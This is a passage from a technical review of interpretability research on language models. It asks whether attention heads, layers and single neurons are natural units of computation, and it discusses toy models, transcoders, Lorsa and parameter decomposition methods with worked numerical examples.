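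Franco and Crovella (2024) found in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that a single head uses different directions for different inputs. They split each attention score in GPT-2 small into up to 64 terms, one for each singular direction of the QK matrix. On the same name task, 20 or fewer terms usually accounted for the score, and often only two or three did. But their definition of an unneeded term is broad. They discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, so a score made up of 8, 3 and −3 counts as having one important term. As with the earlier cancelling pair, removing just one of the two discarded terms would change the score.

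A head's functions also may not lie at right angles to each other. Suppose a head has two functions of strength 1, each of which reads and writes its own direction, and the two directions are 60 degrees apart. One singular direction then lies halfway between them, with a strength of 1.5, and the other lies at right angles to the first, with a strength of 0.5, so neither matches either function. Singular directions can therefore show that a head uses different parts of itself on different inputs, but they don't reliably separate its functions.

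### A function that needs two heads

Research on functions spread over several heads began with toy models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* introduced one built on skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, predict C". Take two rules that share their first token:

- after an earlier 0, the token 1 leads to 4
- after an earlier 0, the token 2 leads to 5

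A head that attends from 1 or 2 back to 0 can't follow both rules. Its OV circuit receives only the 0, so it writes the same output for 1 and 2, just like the head for "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". When the researchers trained small models on more of these rules than the models had heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads. The researchers called this attention head superposition, by analogy with features in superposition.

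Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* explained a simpler model with only two heads. Head P attends from the current token to itself and raises the score of the answer that would be right if a 0 had come earlier. Head Q attends to the 0 if there is one and then writes nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and cancels what head P wrote. If head P adds 10 to a score, the results are:

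| Text | Head P | Head Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | +10 for 4 | 0 | +10 for 4 |
| 0 … 2 | +10 for 5 | 0 | +10 for 5 |
| 1, with no 0 before it | +10 for 4 | −10 for 4 | 0 |
| 2, with no 0 before it | +10 for 5 | −10 for 5 | 0 |

Without head Q, the model would predict 4 after every 1. Studied alone on texts that contain a 0, head Q seems to do nothing. Neither head carries out any of the rules by itself, but the pair can handle a large number of them with no error. (Trained models blur this division of labour, and each head takes the role of P for some rules and Q for others.)

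The researchers were then no longer sure that "superposition" was the right word. A critic went further in an online comment and argued that the task divides naturally into two steps, one for each head, and that the researchers had counted the wrong things. On this view, the model has two heads and two functions, and the rules are only the combined result of those functions. A function can thus depend on several heads even when a layer has no more functions than heads.

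The comment appeared under a post by Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, which describes another way for two heads to share a function. Their model has to identify a pair of numbers between 1 and 4 that appeared earlier in the text. Each head attends to only one number at a time, in a fixed order of priority. The first head's order is 2, 3, 4, 1, and the second's is 1, 4, 3, 2.

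Suppose the text contains 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3, which implies that there is no 2, so the pair must be 3 with 1, 3 or 4. The second attends to 4, which implies that there is no 1, so the pair must be 4 with 2, 3 or 4. Each head raises the scores of its three candidate pairs, and only the pair of 3 and 4 is raised by both. Greenspan and Wynroe found that a single head at least four dimensions wide can also solve this task, so training can spread a function over two heads even when one would be enough.

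### Five functions in two heads

A later toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of January 2024, comes closer to superposition as defined for features. It starts with five attention functions, each with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, and has to represent them with two heads. Head $h$ uses a weighted sum of the five patterns, with weights $M_{h1}$ to $M_{h5}$, and the same weighted sum of the five OV matrices. The strength with which the pattern of function $a$ moves the information of function $b$ is then

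$$s_{ab} = M_{1a}M_{1b} + M_{2a}M_{2b}$$

Ideally, $s_{ab}$ would be 1 when $a$ and $b$ are the same function and 0 otherwise. But it is the dot product of two two-dimensional vectors, and five of these can't all be at right angles to each other. If they were spread evenly around a circle, $s_{ab}$ would be 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. This is the same kind of interference as in the example with three directions at 120 degrees. The trained model arranged the functions in a regular geometric pattern, much like features in superposition, but usually only when the OV matrices were sparse.

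The toy model is given the five attention patterns and can add and subtract them freely. In a real head, a softmax produces the pattern, so its entries are never negative and always sum to one. The toy model therefore shows how heads could share functions if they could produce the mixed patterns, but it doesn't show whether they can.

### Multitoken transcoders

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, looked for shared functions in a real language model with 18 layers. They trained multitoken transcoders, each with 100,000 features, to imitate the model's layers. Unlike the units of an ordinary transcoder, these features can also move information between positions. Each one combines the attention patterns of the original heads:

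$$\text{output}_i = \sum_f \vec d_f \sum_j \Big(\sum_h \ell_{f,h}\,A^h_{ij}\Big)\,e_f(x_j)$$

Here $e_f(x_j)$ is the activity of feature $f$ at position $j$, and $\vec d_f$ is the direction it writes. The learned coefficient $\ell_{f,h}$ is how much the feature uses the pattern of head $h$, and it can be positive or negative.

Jermyn and colleagues measured how much the sharing matters by training a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret, because they more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers call this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition and present all their results as preliminary.

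Heads with identical patterns can't explain the difference, because the transcoder takes only patterns from the heads, and a feature restricted to one of two identical heads would lose nothing. The difference could arise if three heads moved the same information, each for a separate function. The unrestricted transcoder could then use one feature for all three heads, while the restricted one would need three. This would raise the number of active features without any function being spread over heads. It explains less easily why the restricted features connected unrelated tokens. We would expect those connections if a single head's pattern mixed several functions and a combination of heads cancelled the unwanted ones.

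The induction features give some support to the idea that attention functions follow ordinary heads. They relied mainly on known induction heads, and many used almost exactly the same combination of heads. These features may be parts of one broader function, because each can write in only one direction while copying requires many. Jermyn and colleagues grouped the features by the heads they used to see whether attention functions came in distinct sizes, but found a smooth range of group sizes.

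### Low-rank sparse attention

The multitoken transcoder takes its attention patterns from the original heads. Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, learns its own. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small ones, and the 32 heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000. Each small head reads one direction and writes one direction:

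$$z^h_i = \sum_j A^h_{ij}\,(\vec w^h_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top }K} z^h_i\,\vec w^h_o$$

At each position, only the $K$ heads with the largest $z$ contribute, where $K$ is 64 for Pythia and 128 for Llama. Training makes the output match that of the original layer.

The small heads were about as easy to interpret as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Many were narrow versions of known heads, such as one that performs induction only for the word "you". In Llama, for the prompt "36+62=", three small heads moved information about the first number. One was active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. So even with the layer split into thousands of heads, it still took several of them to move information about one number.

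He and colleagues then calculated how much each original head in Pythia-160M contributed to each small head, and counted how many original heads it took to account for 90% of the total:

| Original heads needed | Share of small heads |
|---|---|
| One | About half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

By this measure, half of the functions each belong to a single original head. Some of the others may not be strong evidence of sharing. For instance, the small head for "you" draws almost equally on two original heads that both perform induction. If those two heads have similar attention patterns, dividing them into two heads has little effect on what the layer does.

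The small heads are not fully independent, because groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama share the same query and key weights. Each group therefore resembles an ordinary head whose output directions switch on and off separately. The method worked much worse when He and colleagues made the queries and keys narrower than the original ones, or used fewer sets of them than there were original heads. This suggests that where a head attends is harder to break into simple pieces than what information it moves.

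In a control experiment, He and colleagues made Lorsa use the original heads' query and key weights, so that every small head followed the pattern of one original head. This version left 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 11.3% when Lorsa learned its own query and key weights. They take the gap as a sign that Lorsa learns patterns that the original heads lack, but the gap is small, which favours the original heads. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the two- to fourfold difference for multitoken transcoders, because a small reduction in error can require many more active parts.

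### The attention score as a sum over pairs

Transcoders and Lorsa train a substitute for the attention layer. Bushnaq and colleagues' method, VPD, divides the layer's own weights, which also makes it possible to split up the attention pattern. The query matrix of a layer is a stack of the matrices of all its heads. A subcomponent of that matrix reads one direction of the residual stream, $\vec V_{Q,c}$, and writes to all the heads at once. If $\vec U^h_{Q,c}$ is the part it writes to head $h$, then

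$$W^h_Q = \sum_c \vec U^h_{Q,c}\,(\vec V_{Q,c})^\top, \qquad W^h_K = \sum_{c'} \vec U^h_{K,c'}\,(\vec V_{K,c'})^\top$$

Multiplying these out turns the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ into a sum over pairs, each with one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent:

$$x_i^\top (W^h_Q)^\top W^h_K\,x_j = \sum_{c,\,c'} \underbrace{(\vec V_{Q,c}^\top x_i)}_{\text{query match}}\;\underbrace{(\vec U^h_{Q,c})^\top \vec U^h_{K,c'}}_{\text{coupling in head } h}\;\underbrace{(\vec V_{K,c'}^\top x_j)}_{\text{key match}}$$

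The two matches are the same for every head, and only the coupling differs. The model uses rotary position encoding, which places a rotation between the two $\vec U$ vectors, so the coupling also depends on the distance between the positions.

A small example has one pair that is active on every token, and another whose query part responds to "is" and whose key part responds to "it":

| Pair | Query match | Key match | Coupling in head P | Coupling in head Q | Adds to score in P | Adds to score in Q |
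|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| "is" with "it" | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The score from "is" to "it" is 6.5 in head P and 2 in head Q. If the earlier word is "she", the key match of the second pair is zero, and the score in head P falls to 0.5. That pair's query part still responds to "is" but no longer affects either head's score.

Jermyn and colleagues had tried a similar approach for attention patterns, but each query feature could interact with only one key feature. They couldn't reproduce the patterns well with a reasonable number of active features. VPD lets every query subcomponent interact with every key subcomponent. The second layer of the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 possible pairs.

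### Attention to recent tokens

Bushnaq and colleagues examined three attention behaviours in that layer, whose heads are numbered 0 to 5. Researchers would usually call head 1 a previous-token head, because about 60% of its attention goes to the token just before the current one. Several other heads also attend to that token, but less strongly.

The largest query subcomponent, q:316, is needed on 96.7% of tokens, and the largest key subcomponent, k:329, on 99.8%. Since both are almost always active, together they act much like a fixed bias that depends only on the distance between tokens. This raises attention at short distances and has a weak or negative effect at long ones, in head 1 and in other heads.

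Two interventions support this account. The researchers removed query subcomponents one at a time and measured the average attention at each distance. Removing q:316 strongly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that otherwise attended to them, while removing any other had no visible effect. They also subtracted only the contribution of the pair q:316 and k:329 from the attention scores on example texts. This eliminated attention to recent tokens in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong.

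However, the heads don't seem to move the same information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that the heads' OV circuits read from, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary. For most pairs of heads, the overlap was about as large as for random matrices, or slightly smaller. Each head may therefore carry a different part of the information in the recent tokens. The heads' attention patterns are similar but not identical, so a component that spans them is somewhat stronger evidence against heads as modules than one that spans two heads with the same pattern.

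### Punctuation, and "there is"

The same query subcomponent, q:316, also takes part in another behaviour with k:119, a key subcomponent needed on 16% of tokens. k:119 responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and a few common words such as "the". Together they direct attention to the most recent boundary in the text, which may help the model close a bracket or continue a list.

This pair acts at different distances in different heads. Heads 0 and 5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back, head 4 attends to boundaries much further back, and head 2 responds only weakly and only to very recent ones. A component that spans heads that differ this much would be stronger evidence against treating heads as modules than the previous-token pair is. But the evidence for it is limited to coupling strengths and example texts, with no ablation like the one for q:316. The results could also be described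 as each head having its own boundary detector with its own range, with the detectors sharing a way of recognising boundaries.

The remaining behaviour is more specialised. The query subcomponent q:308 responds to linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remain". It is usually needed only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem", and not in phrases like "she is". As in the example above, it has no effect unless a matching key subcomponent is active earlier in the text. The two matching key subcomponents are k:218, which responds to "it", and k:485, which responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it".

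The two pairs partly duplicate each other, but in the phrase "make it probable", only the first directs attention to "it". Four value subcomponents tend to be needed alongside either partner, and a fifth is associated only with k:485. The detector is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Unlike the other two behaviours, this one sits mainly in head 3, with a small contribution from head 5 and almost none from the rest. In these three cases, the subcomponents that are active on nearly every token are spread over many heads, while the most selective one nearly follows the division into heads. Three cases from one layer of a small model aren't enough to establish a rule, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that the decomposition of this layer's MLP was faulty.

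### What the spread of weights shows

Most of the query and key subcomponents in this layer have sizeable weights in every head, and none lies entirely within a single head. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this only weak evidence that the computation is spread across heads.

Caution is justified because VPD decomposes the stacked matrix, so every subcomponent spans all six heads by default. The training penalties don't depend on how many heads a subcomponent spans. If two heads attend to the same thing on the same tokens, one subcomponent covering both incurs half the penalty of two separate ones. VPD would therefore merge them even if the heads used the result in unrelated ways. Large weights can also have no effect, for example when the keys contain nothing in the direction that the query part writes.

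The ablation of q:316 rules out this last possibility, because attention changed in each of the heads concerned, but it doesn't rule out the merging. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't affect one another's attention patterns, so removing a shared signal would have the same result whether the heads carried out one function together or several similar ones separately. Removing the subcomponent from one head at a time could distinguish these cases by showing whether the other heads still provide what later layers use.

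A month after the VPD results appeared, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected some attention functions are spread over several heads but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They were looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. The previous-token pair doesn't meet that standard, because head 1 is easy to recognise by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues show that heads share weights for recognising when to attend, which is compatible with each head having its own functions. They don't claim to have found attention superposition, a term they reserve for layers with more functions than heads.

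Running VPD with each subcomponent confined to one head, a control like the one for multitoken transcoders, would help settle how much the sharing matters. If VPD then needed many more subcomponents for the same accuracy and robustness, that would be evidence for components that span heads, unless the increase came only from counting the same signal once for each head that uses it.

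## Mechanisms that run through several layers

Layers run in sequence, unlike heads in the same layer, which run in parallel. A circuit can therefore have steps in successive layers, as induction does, and nobody disputes this. It is easily confused with the claim that several layers hold one function jointly, so that no single layer contains it. Only joint functions count against treating layers as modules, because each step in a chain can still fit within one layer.

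*Interpretability in Parameter Space* gives a hypothetical example of the joint case, in which a network stores the fact that the sky is blue as a single mechanism spread across neurons in many layers. A network could also store the whole fact twice, once in each of two layers.

Experiments can distinguish these arrangements. Suppose a network gives the right answer a score of 10, and layer A runs before layer B. In a chain, A writes a marker, and B adds 10 only if the marker is present. In a joint function, A adds 6 and B adds 4. With duplicates, either layer can add the full 10, and the score can't exceed 10.

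| Arrangement | Score without A | Score without B | Score if A's result reaches the output but not B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint function | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Duplicates | 10 | 10 | 10 |

To show that layers perform a function jointly, one has to remove one layer's part and also check whether the later part still works without the earlier part's result.

### A toy network with 100 functions in two layers

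The clearest example of a joint function is in a toy network designed to have one. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* took the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons and split the neurons between two MLP layers, 25 in each. To see which neurons serve which function, the researchers multiplied how strongly each neuron reads the function's input by how strongly it affects the function's output. The functions drew on neurons in both layers, although the network could have computed half of the functions in each.

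APD's components spanned both layers, but they matched the functions less cleanly than in the one-layer network, and more of them mixed two functions.

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the experiment with SPD and added a network with 102 functions and 17 neurons in each of three layers. In the matrices that feed the neurons, SPD found one subcomponent per function in every layer. In the matrices that carry the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream, the network needed nearly all the subcomponents on every input, so the researchers treated these matrices as one large component spanning all the layers, as they had treated the single output matrix of the one-layer network. The results varied with the random seed, and the researchers suspect unlucky starting points were the cause.

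Each subcomponent that SPD finds lies in one matrix. The researchers grouped subcomponents from different layers by function, which they already knew, so SPD itself didn't discover that these pieces belong together. The case for one large output component is weaker still, because two matrices can both be needed on every input while doing different things.

The task also makes the layers almost interchangeable, because no function has to be computed in successive steps and the residual stream carries every input to each layer. If the second layer makes little use of the first layer's output, the two behave much like a single layer of 50 neurons split in half, and the boundary between them has as little effect as the boundary between two heads with the same attention pattern. The toy network shows that training can spread a function over layers when nothing favours keeping it in one. It is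 weaker evidence about language models, where later layers depend heavily on earlier ones.

Both methods are biased against finding functions that span several layers. APD penalises a component for the number of independent directions it uses, summed over the layers, so the same computation is penalised more when it is spread across layers. SPD penalises each needed subcomponent, so a function with a piece in each of two layers is penalised twice. The researchers acknowledge this bias in both papers and would like a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on layers.

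### One dictionary for two attention layers

Jermyn and colleagues looked for sharing between layers in the 18-layer language model that they also used for multitoken transcoders. They chose layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads, and recorded the value vectors, which hold the information that attention can move, from every head in both layers. They then trained three sparse autoencoders, one on each layer's values and one on both layers' values joined end to end.

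At the same error, the joint dictionary needed about half as many active features as the two separate dictionaries combined. With the same number of active features, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower. Jermyn and colleagues call this significant evidence of cross-layer attention representations, though this result is as preliminary as their others.

We would also expect a factor of two if the layers read the same information. The residual stream at layer 10 still contains much of what it contained at layer 4. If a feature for "this word is a surname" is present at both depths, it appears twice across separate dictionaries but only once in a joint dictionary. The saving would then come from features persisting in the stream, even if each layer used the surname feature to carry out a complete function by itself. To measure how much of the saving comes from this persistence, one could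 train the same dictionaries on values computed by applying random value matrices to the same residual streams.

The researchers added the errors of the two separate dictionaries and divided by $\sqrt2$, which may also favour the joint dictionary. If normalised error means the share of variance left unexplained, and both layers vary equally, they should have divided by 2 to get the average. Two errors of 0.2 would then count as 0.28, making the separate dictionaries look about 41% worse than they are.

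### What cross-layer transcoders assume

Cross-layer transcoders make sharing between layers part of the design. Each unit reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

$$\hat y^{\,l} = \sum_{l' \le l}\,\sum_f a^{l'}_f\;\vec d^{\;l' \to l}_f$$

Here $\hat y^{\,l}$ is the imitation of the MLP output at layer $l$, $a^{l'}_f$ is the activity of unit $f$, which reads at layer $l'$, and $\vec d^{\;l' \to l}_f$ is the direction that the unit writes at layer $l$. The design assumes that the network computes a feature once, at one layer, and that later layers respond to it in fixed proportion to its activity.

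That assumption can make a chain look like a joint function. Suppose a neuron in layer 1 writes 1 to the stream, and a neuron in layer 2 responds by writing 3. A single cross-layer transcoder unit can produce the same outputs by a different mechanism, reading the original input at layer 1 and writing both the 1 and the 3. Hiding the first neuron's output from layer 2 removes the 3 in the original network but not in the transcoder, where the layer 1 unit writes the 3 directly.

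This shortcut can be useful for briefly describing which information reaches the output. But a unit that writes to six layers isn't evidence that those layers share a function in the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues object more broadly that transcoders can represent computations that the original architecture can't, so researchers need to know roughly what form the computation takes before choosing a suitable replacement.

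Jermyn and colleagues also combined cross-layer transcoders with dictionaries for attention outputs. Letting these dictionaries span layers improved the tradeoff between error and the number of active features, and made the diagrams of information flow somewhat simpler. They see this as some evidence for cross-layer representations, but persistent information and the transcoder shortcut could both have contributed.

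### Grouping subcomponents by description length

VPD avoids the shortcut because every combination of its subcomponents is a set of weights that the original network could have. But it can't determine whether functions span layers, because each subcomponent lies in a single weight matrix. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that recovering a mechanism that spans several layers requires grouping the subcomponents afterwards.

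Bushnaq and colleagues propose a rule based on description length. Suppose the subcomponents form $k$ groups. A group counts as active at a token position if any of its members has a causal importance above 0.01. If group $i$ is active at $s_i$ positions and contains $r_i$ rank-one pieces, the total cost is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big)$$

Each time a group is active, naming it in the description takes $\log_2 k$ bits, and a reader has to inspect its weights, which adds $\alpha$ per piece. Merging two groups means that only one name is needed when both are active, but when only one is active, the description includes weights that aren't needed at that position.

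Take two single subcomponents that are each active at 1,000 positions, 500 of them in common. Kept separate, they require 2,000 entries with one piece each. Merged, they form a group that is active wherever either of them is, at 1,500 positions, with two pieces each time. With $k = 10{,}000$, so that $\log_2 k \approx 13.3$, the costs are:

| $\alpha$ | Separate | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 × 14.3 ≈ 28,600 | 1,500 × 15.3 ≈ 22,900 |
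| 10 | 2,000 × 23.3 ≈ 46,600 | 1,500 × 33.3 ≈ 49,900 |

The rule merges them in the first case and keeps them apart in the second. In general, let both subcomponents be active at $s$ positions, and let $co$ be the probability that one is active given that the other is. The merged group is active at $(2 - co)\,s$ positions. Ignoring the tiny difference between $k$ and $k-1$, merging lowers the cost if

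$$(2 - co)(\log_2 k + 2\alpha) < 2\,(\log_2 k + \alpha) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha < \frac{co}{1 - co}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

For 10,000 groups, this gives:

| Co-occurrence | Merge if $\alpha$ is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 60 |

$\alpha$ largely determines how many components span several layers. Two subcomponents merge if they share just over 13% of their positions when $\alpha = 1$, but they must share about 60% when $\alpha = 10$. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully, because most subcomponents were easy to interpret alone, and they rarely used the groups in their analysis.

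The algorithm begins with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. It usually picks at random from the five or so merges that give the lowest objective value, which helps it avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice. It continues until only one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the objective value.

The rule also compares subcomponents only at the same token position. In induction, the query subcomponent is active at the current token and the key subcomponent at an earlier one, so the two might never be active at the same position. The rule therefore misses many mechanisms that connect layers through attention.

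Even at a single position, co-occurrence can't distinguish a chain, where one subcomponent triggers another, from two halves of one function. If a subcomponent in layer 1 always triggers one in layer 3, the two are active together every time, so the rule merges them. The rule also doesn't correct for chance co-occurrence. Two unrelated subcomponents that are each active on 97% of tokens have a co-occurrence of 0.97, so they merge for any $\alpha$ below about 215.

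### Later tests of grouping

*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* links subcomponents by the Pearson correlation between their importance scores, then groups them with spectral clustering. This measure accounts for chance because the correlation is zero for unrelated subcomponents, however often they are active. The method recovered the known circuits of synthetic models. In small language models, it found clusters across several layers that seem to track important entities or verb tense. The paper presents these clusters as hypotheses for later causal tests.

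*Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* (Mayner) compares ten measures for grouping subcomponents. It appeared on the website of Goodfire, the company that develops VPD. The preregistered prediction was that Fisher similarity, which is based on how subcomponents affect the model's output, would be the best measure. The test used 20 decompositions of toy networks with one to three layers. The prediction was wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the known functions, Fisher similarity scored −0.01, while co-occurrence of the importance scores reached 0.99.

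Rounding the scores to zero or one at a threshold of 0.01, as the description-length rule does, lowered the result for co-occurrence to 0.76. A threshold of 0.1 gave 0.98. This suggests that the rule's groups may depend on its threshold as well as on $\alpha$.

In the answer key, pieces in different layers are one mechanism if they serve the same input. Those pieces are active exactly when that input is present, so co-occurrence is almost certain to find them. The near-perfect result therefore doesn't show that co-occurrence can identify joint functions. In a separate set of 27 decompositions with planted groups, where the importance scores contained no useful signal, co-occurrence did no better than chance and Fisher similarity scored 0.36.

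Mayner also tested several of the measures on the four-layer language model that VPD had decomposed, for which the correct groups are unknown. With 1,024 groups, grouping by co-occurrence preserved the model's predictions better than the alternatives when only some groups stayed on. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the selected co-occurrence groups restored 99.9% of the lost log-probability of "her", while the groups from two other measures restored almost none. But removing the co-occurrence groups disturbed unrelated text more, and restoring an answer with everything else off is the weaker kind of removal test. A direct comparison of how the pieces interact produced no result because the co-occurrence groups contained none of the matched pairs it required.

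### How the small language model chooses "her"

Bushnaq and colleagues drew attribution graphs to see how subcomponents in different layers work together. Each node is a subcomponent at one token position, and each link is a gradient-based estimate of how strongly one node influences another. These graphs trace the flow of information, but they cannot be used to compute the model's output.

For "The princess lost", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, a search that included adversarial removals kept 150 subcomponents. The two strongest routes to the answer are easy to follow:

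- **Gender.** At "princess", two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP pass information to a value subcomponent in the fourth layer. The fourth layer's general habit of attending to the previous token then carries it to "lost".
- **Grammar.** At "lost", subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to the verb. Two more in the third layer's MLP then raise the probability of a pronoun.

Removing the attention output subcomponent that delivers the gender information changed the model's top prediction to "his". The graph for "The prince lost" has 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the first graph, at the same positions. The shared subcomponents include the verb route but not the subcomponents for female gender. The subcomponents that replace those respond to both male and female contexts, which suggests that "his" is the default.

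Most of this looks like a chain in which one layer detects gender and another moves that information. The division of functions isn't perfectly clean, since one of the first-layer subcomponents for female gender is also active on scientific text. The graph is also incomplete, because the probability of "her" fell to 0.443 when a search weakened the subcomponents outside it.

### How it closes an angle bracket

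The second example is harder to classify. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547, and the graph has 158 subcomponents. Attention in the second, third and fourth layers carries information from the opening bracket to "v". The researchers removed each layer's attention output subcomponents at "v" from the full model:

| Layer | Probability of ">" afterwards | What the model predicts instead |
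|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.015 | No clear answer; the end of the text comes first, at 0.056 |
| Third | 0.02 | Other brackets, such as ")" at 0.279 |
| Fourth, except one piece | 0.498 | Almost no change |

The exception in the fourth layer is a subcomponent that affects the typical size of many signals, and removing it ruins the prediction for reasons unrelated to brackets.

The second and third layers form at least a partial chain. Information that arrives through the second layer helps trigger a query in the third, which then attends to the opening bracket again. Without the third layer's contribution, the model still predicts a closing bracket but no longer identifies which kind.

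The grouping rule found one component that crosses these two layers, joining a value subcomponent in the second layer with two in the third, all needed mainly on left angle brackets. Such a component would count against treating layers as modules, but the rule would produce it whenever two layers respond to the same token. The removals suggest that the two layers use the bracket differently, although they covered far more than this component. A better test would remove the three subcomponents separately and together, then check whether those in the third layer still work without information from the second.

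Two MLP subcomponents, one in the third layer and one in the fourth, are better candidates for a joint function. Both specifically raise the probability of ">". Removing the third-layer subcomponent lowers that probability to 0.243, removing the fourth-layer one lowers it to 0.158, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. These removals divide the odds of ">" by about 3.8, 6.4 and 25. Since 3.8 × 6.4 is about 24, the two effects combine almost as if they were independent.

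Removing both pieces did much more than removing the fourth-layer piece alone, so the third-layer piece does not work mainly through the fourth-layer piece. The pair behaves more like the joint function in the opening table than like a chain. However, Bushnaq and colleagues find links from the third-layer piece to the fourth layer's MLP and conclude that the two are partly connected in series. The removal results also come from a single prompt.

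The kind of removal matters here as well. The researchers also deleted the second layer's attention outputs from the graph. When they fully removed everything outside the graph, the probability of ">" stayed close to 1, so the second layer appeared unnecessary. But it fell to 0.021 when they used an adversarial search to choose what to remove.

### The CSS submodel

A set of weights can also span several layers because one kind of input needs all of those weights. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, gives the largest example. The subcomponents it found for CSS are spread throughout the four-layer model. A submodel made only of these subcomponents tends to repeat "the" when given English text and "count" when given Python code.

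But most of this set isn't a module for CSS, because many of the subcomponents are also active on other text and removing them all would damage much more than CSS. The researchers therefore looked for subcomponents that are often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One, in the fourth layer's MLP, responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing any one of the three examples they present made the model worse at CSS and barely changed its performance on the other languages. Each of these subcomponents lies in a single matrix, so they are evidence that a layer can contain a specialised part, but they don't show that such a part can span several layers.

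The number of subcomponents depends on the chosen inputs. For the two lines "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", targeted decomposition of the four-layer model found 77 subcomponents, while the same lines activate 1,708 in VPD's full decomposition. When two pieces of a matrix are always active together on the chosen text, with constant strengths, the method may combine them into one. When each line was decomposed separately, 69 of the 77 had a close match: 18 only in the numpy decomposition, 19 only in the pandas decomposition and 32 in both. Two runs with different random seeds agreed well, especially on what the subcomponents read.

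Duplicates are a problem for this method too. The researchers tested this on a small model with two attention layers, which they trained to copy a number. During training, they randomly switched off one layer or the other, so each layer learned to do the whole task. Decomposition then missed many of the attention subcomponents and left them in the remainder.

One can detect such a hidden copy by removing a subcomponent from the full model and, separately, from a reduced model with only the needed parts. If the removal does damage only in the reduced model, something left out of that model was compensating in the full one. This check found signs of hidden copies in the CSS decomposition but none for the numpy and pandas lines in a 12-layer model. The check works for only a small fraction of subcomponents, so there could be more copies than it found. So finding all of a function's needed parts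 in one layer doesn't show that the other layers lack the function.

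## The case for single neurons as the units

Parameter decomposition, transcoders and sparse autoencoders are all based on the belief that a single neuron is a poor unit of analysis. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the most natural computational unit of a network, but not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic. Turner and colleagues still held this view in their August 2026 Transformer Circuits Thread paper on interference weights. Since late 2025, however, researchers at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic have argued that most neurons are good units. If they are right, MLP layers are already divided into suitable units and may need no new decomposition.

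### Why neurons looked polysemantic

The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the same network, a car feature seemed to spread into neurons that detect dogs.

The evidence for language models came mostly from ratings. Anthropic's researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a rubric with a maximum of 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

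Ratings like these depend on what the texts that activate a neuron have in common. They can make a neuron look less coherent than it is if the rater doesn't separate its positive and negative activations, or if dissimilar texts lead it to add the same thing to the residual stream.

### Separating the two signs

In the gated MLP layers of most current language models, a neuron has two input directions, $g$ (the gate) and $u$, and one output direction, $w$:

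$$a = \operatorname{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{the neuron adds } a\,w$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into values between −0.28 and 0. The gate is open when $g \cdot x$ is positive. The sign of the activity $a$ then depends on $u \cdot x$, so $a$ can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

Take an invented neuron that responds to chess with positive values and to baking with negative ones:

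| Text | $g \cdot x$ | After SiLU | $u \cdot x$ | Activity $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 | 3.93 | 2 | 7.9 |
| Baking | 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.7 |
| Law | −4 | −0.07 | 2 | −0.1 |

Someone who ranks texts by the size of $a$, ignoring its sign, gets a mixture of chess and baking and concludes that the neuron is polysemantic. Someone who looks only at positive values calls it a chess neuron, and then can't explain why removing it harms predictions about bread. The alternative is to split the activity into two parts that are never negative:

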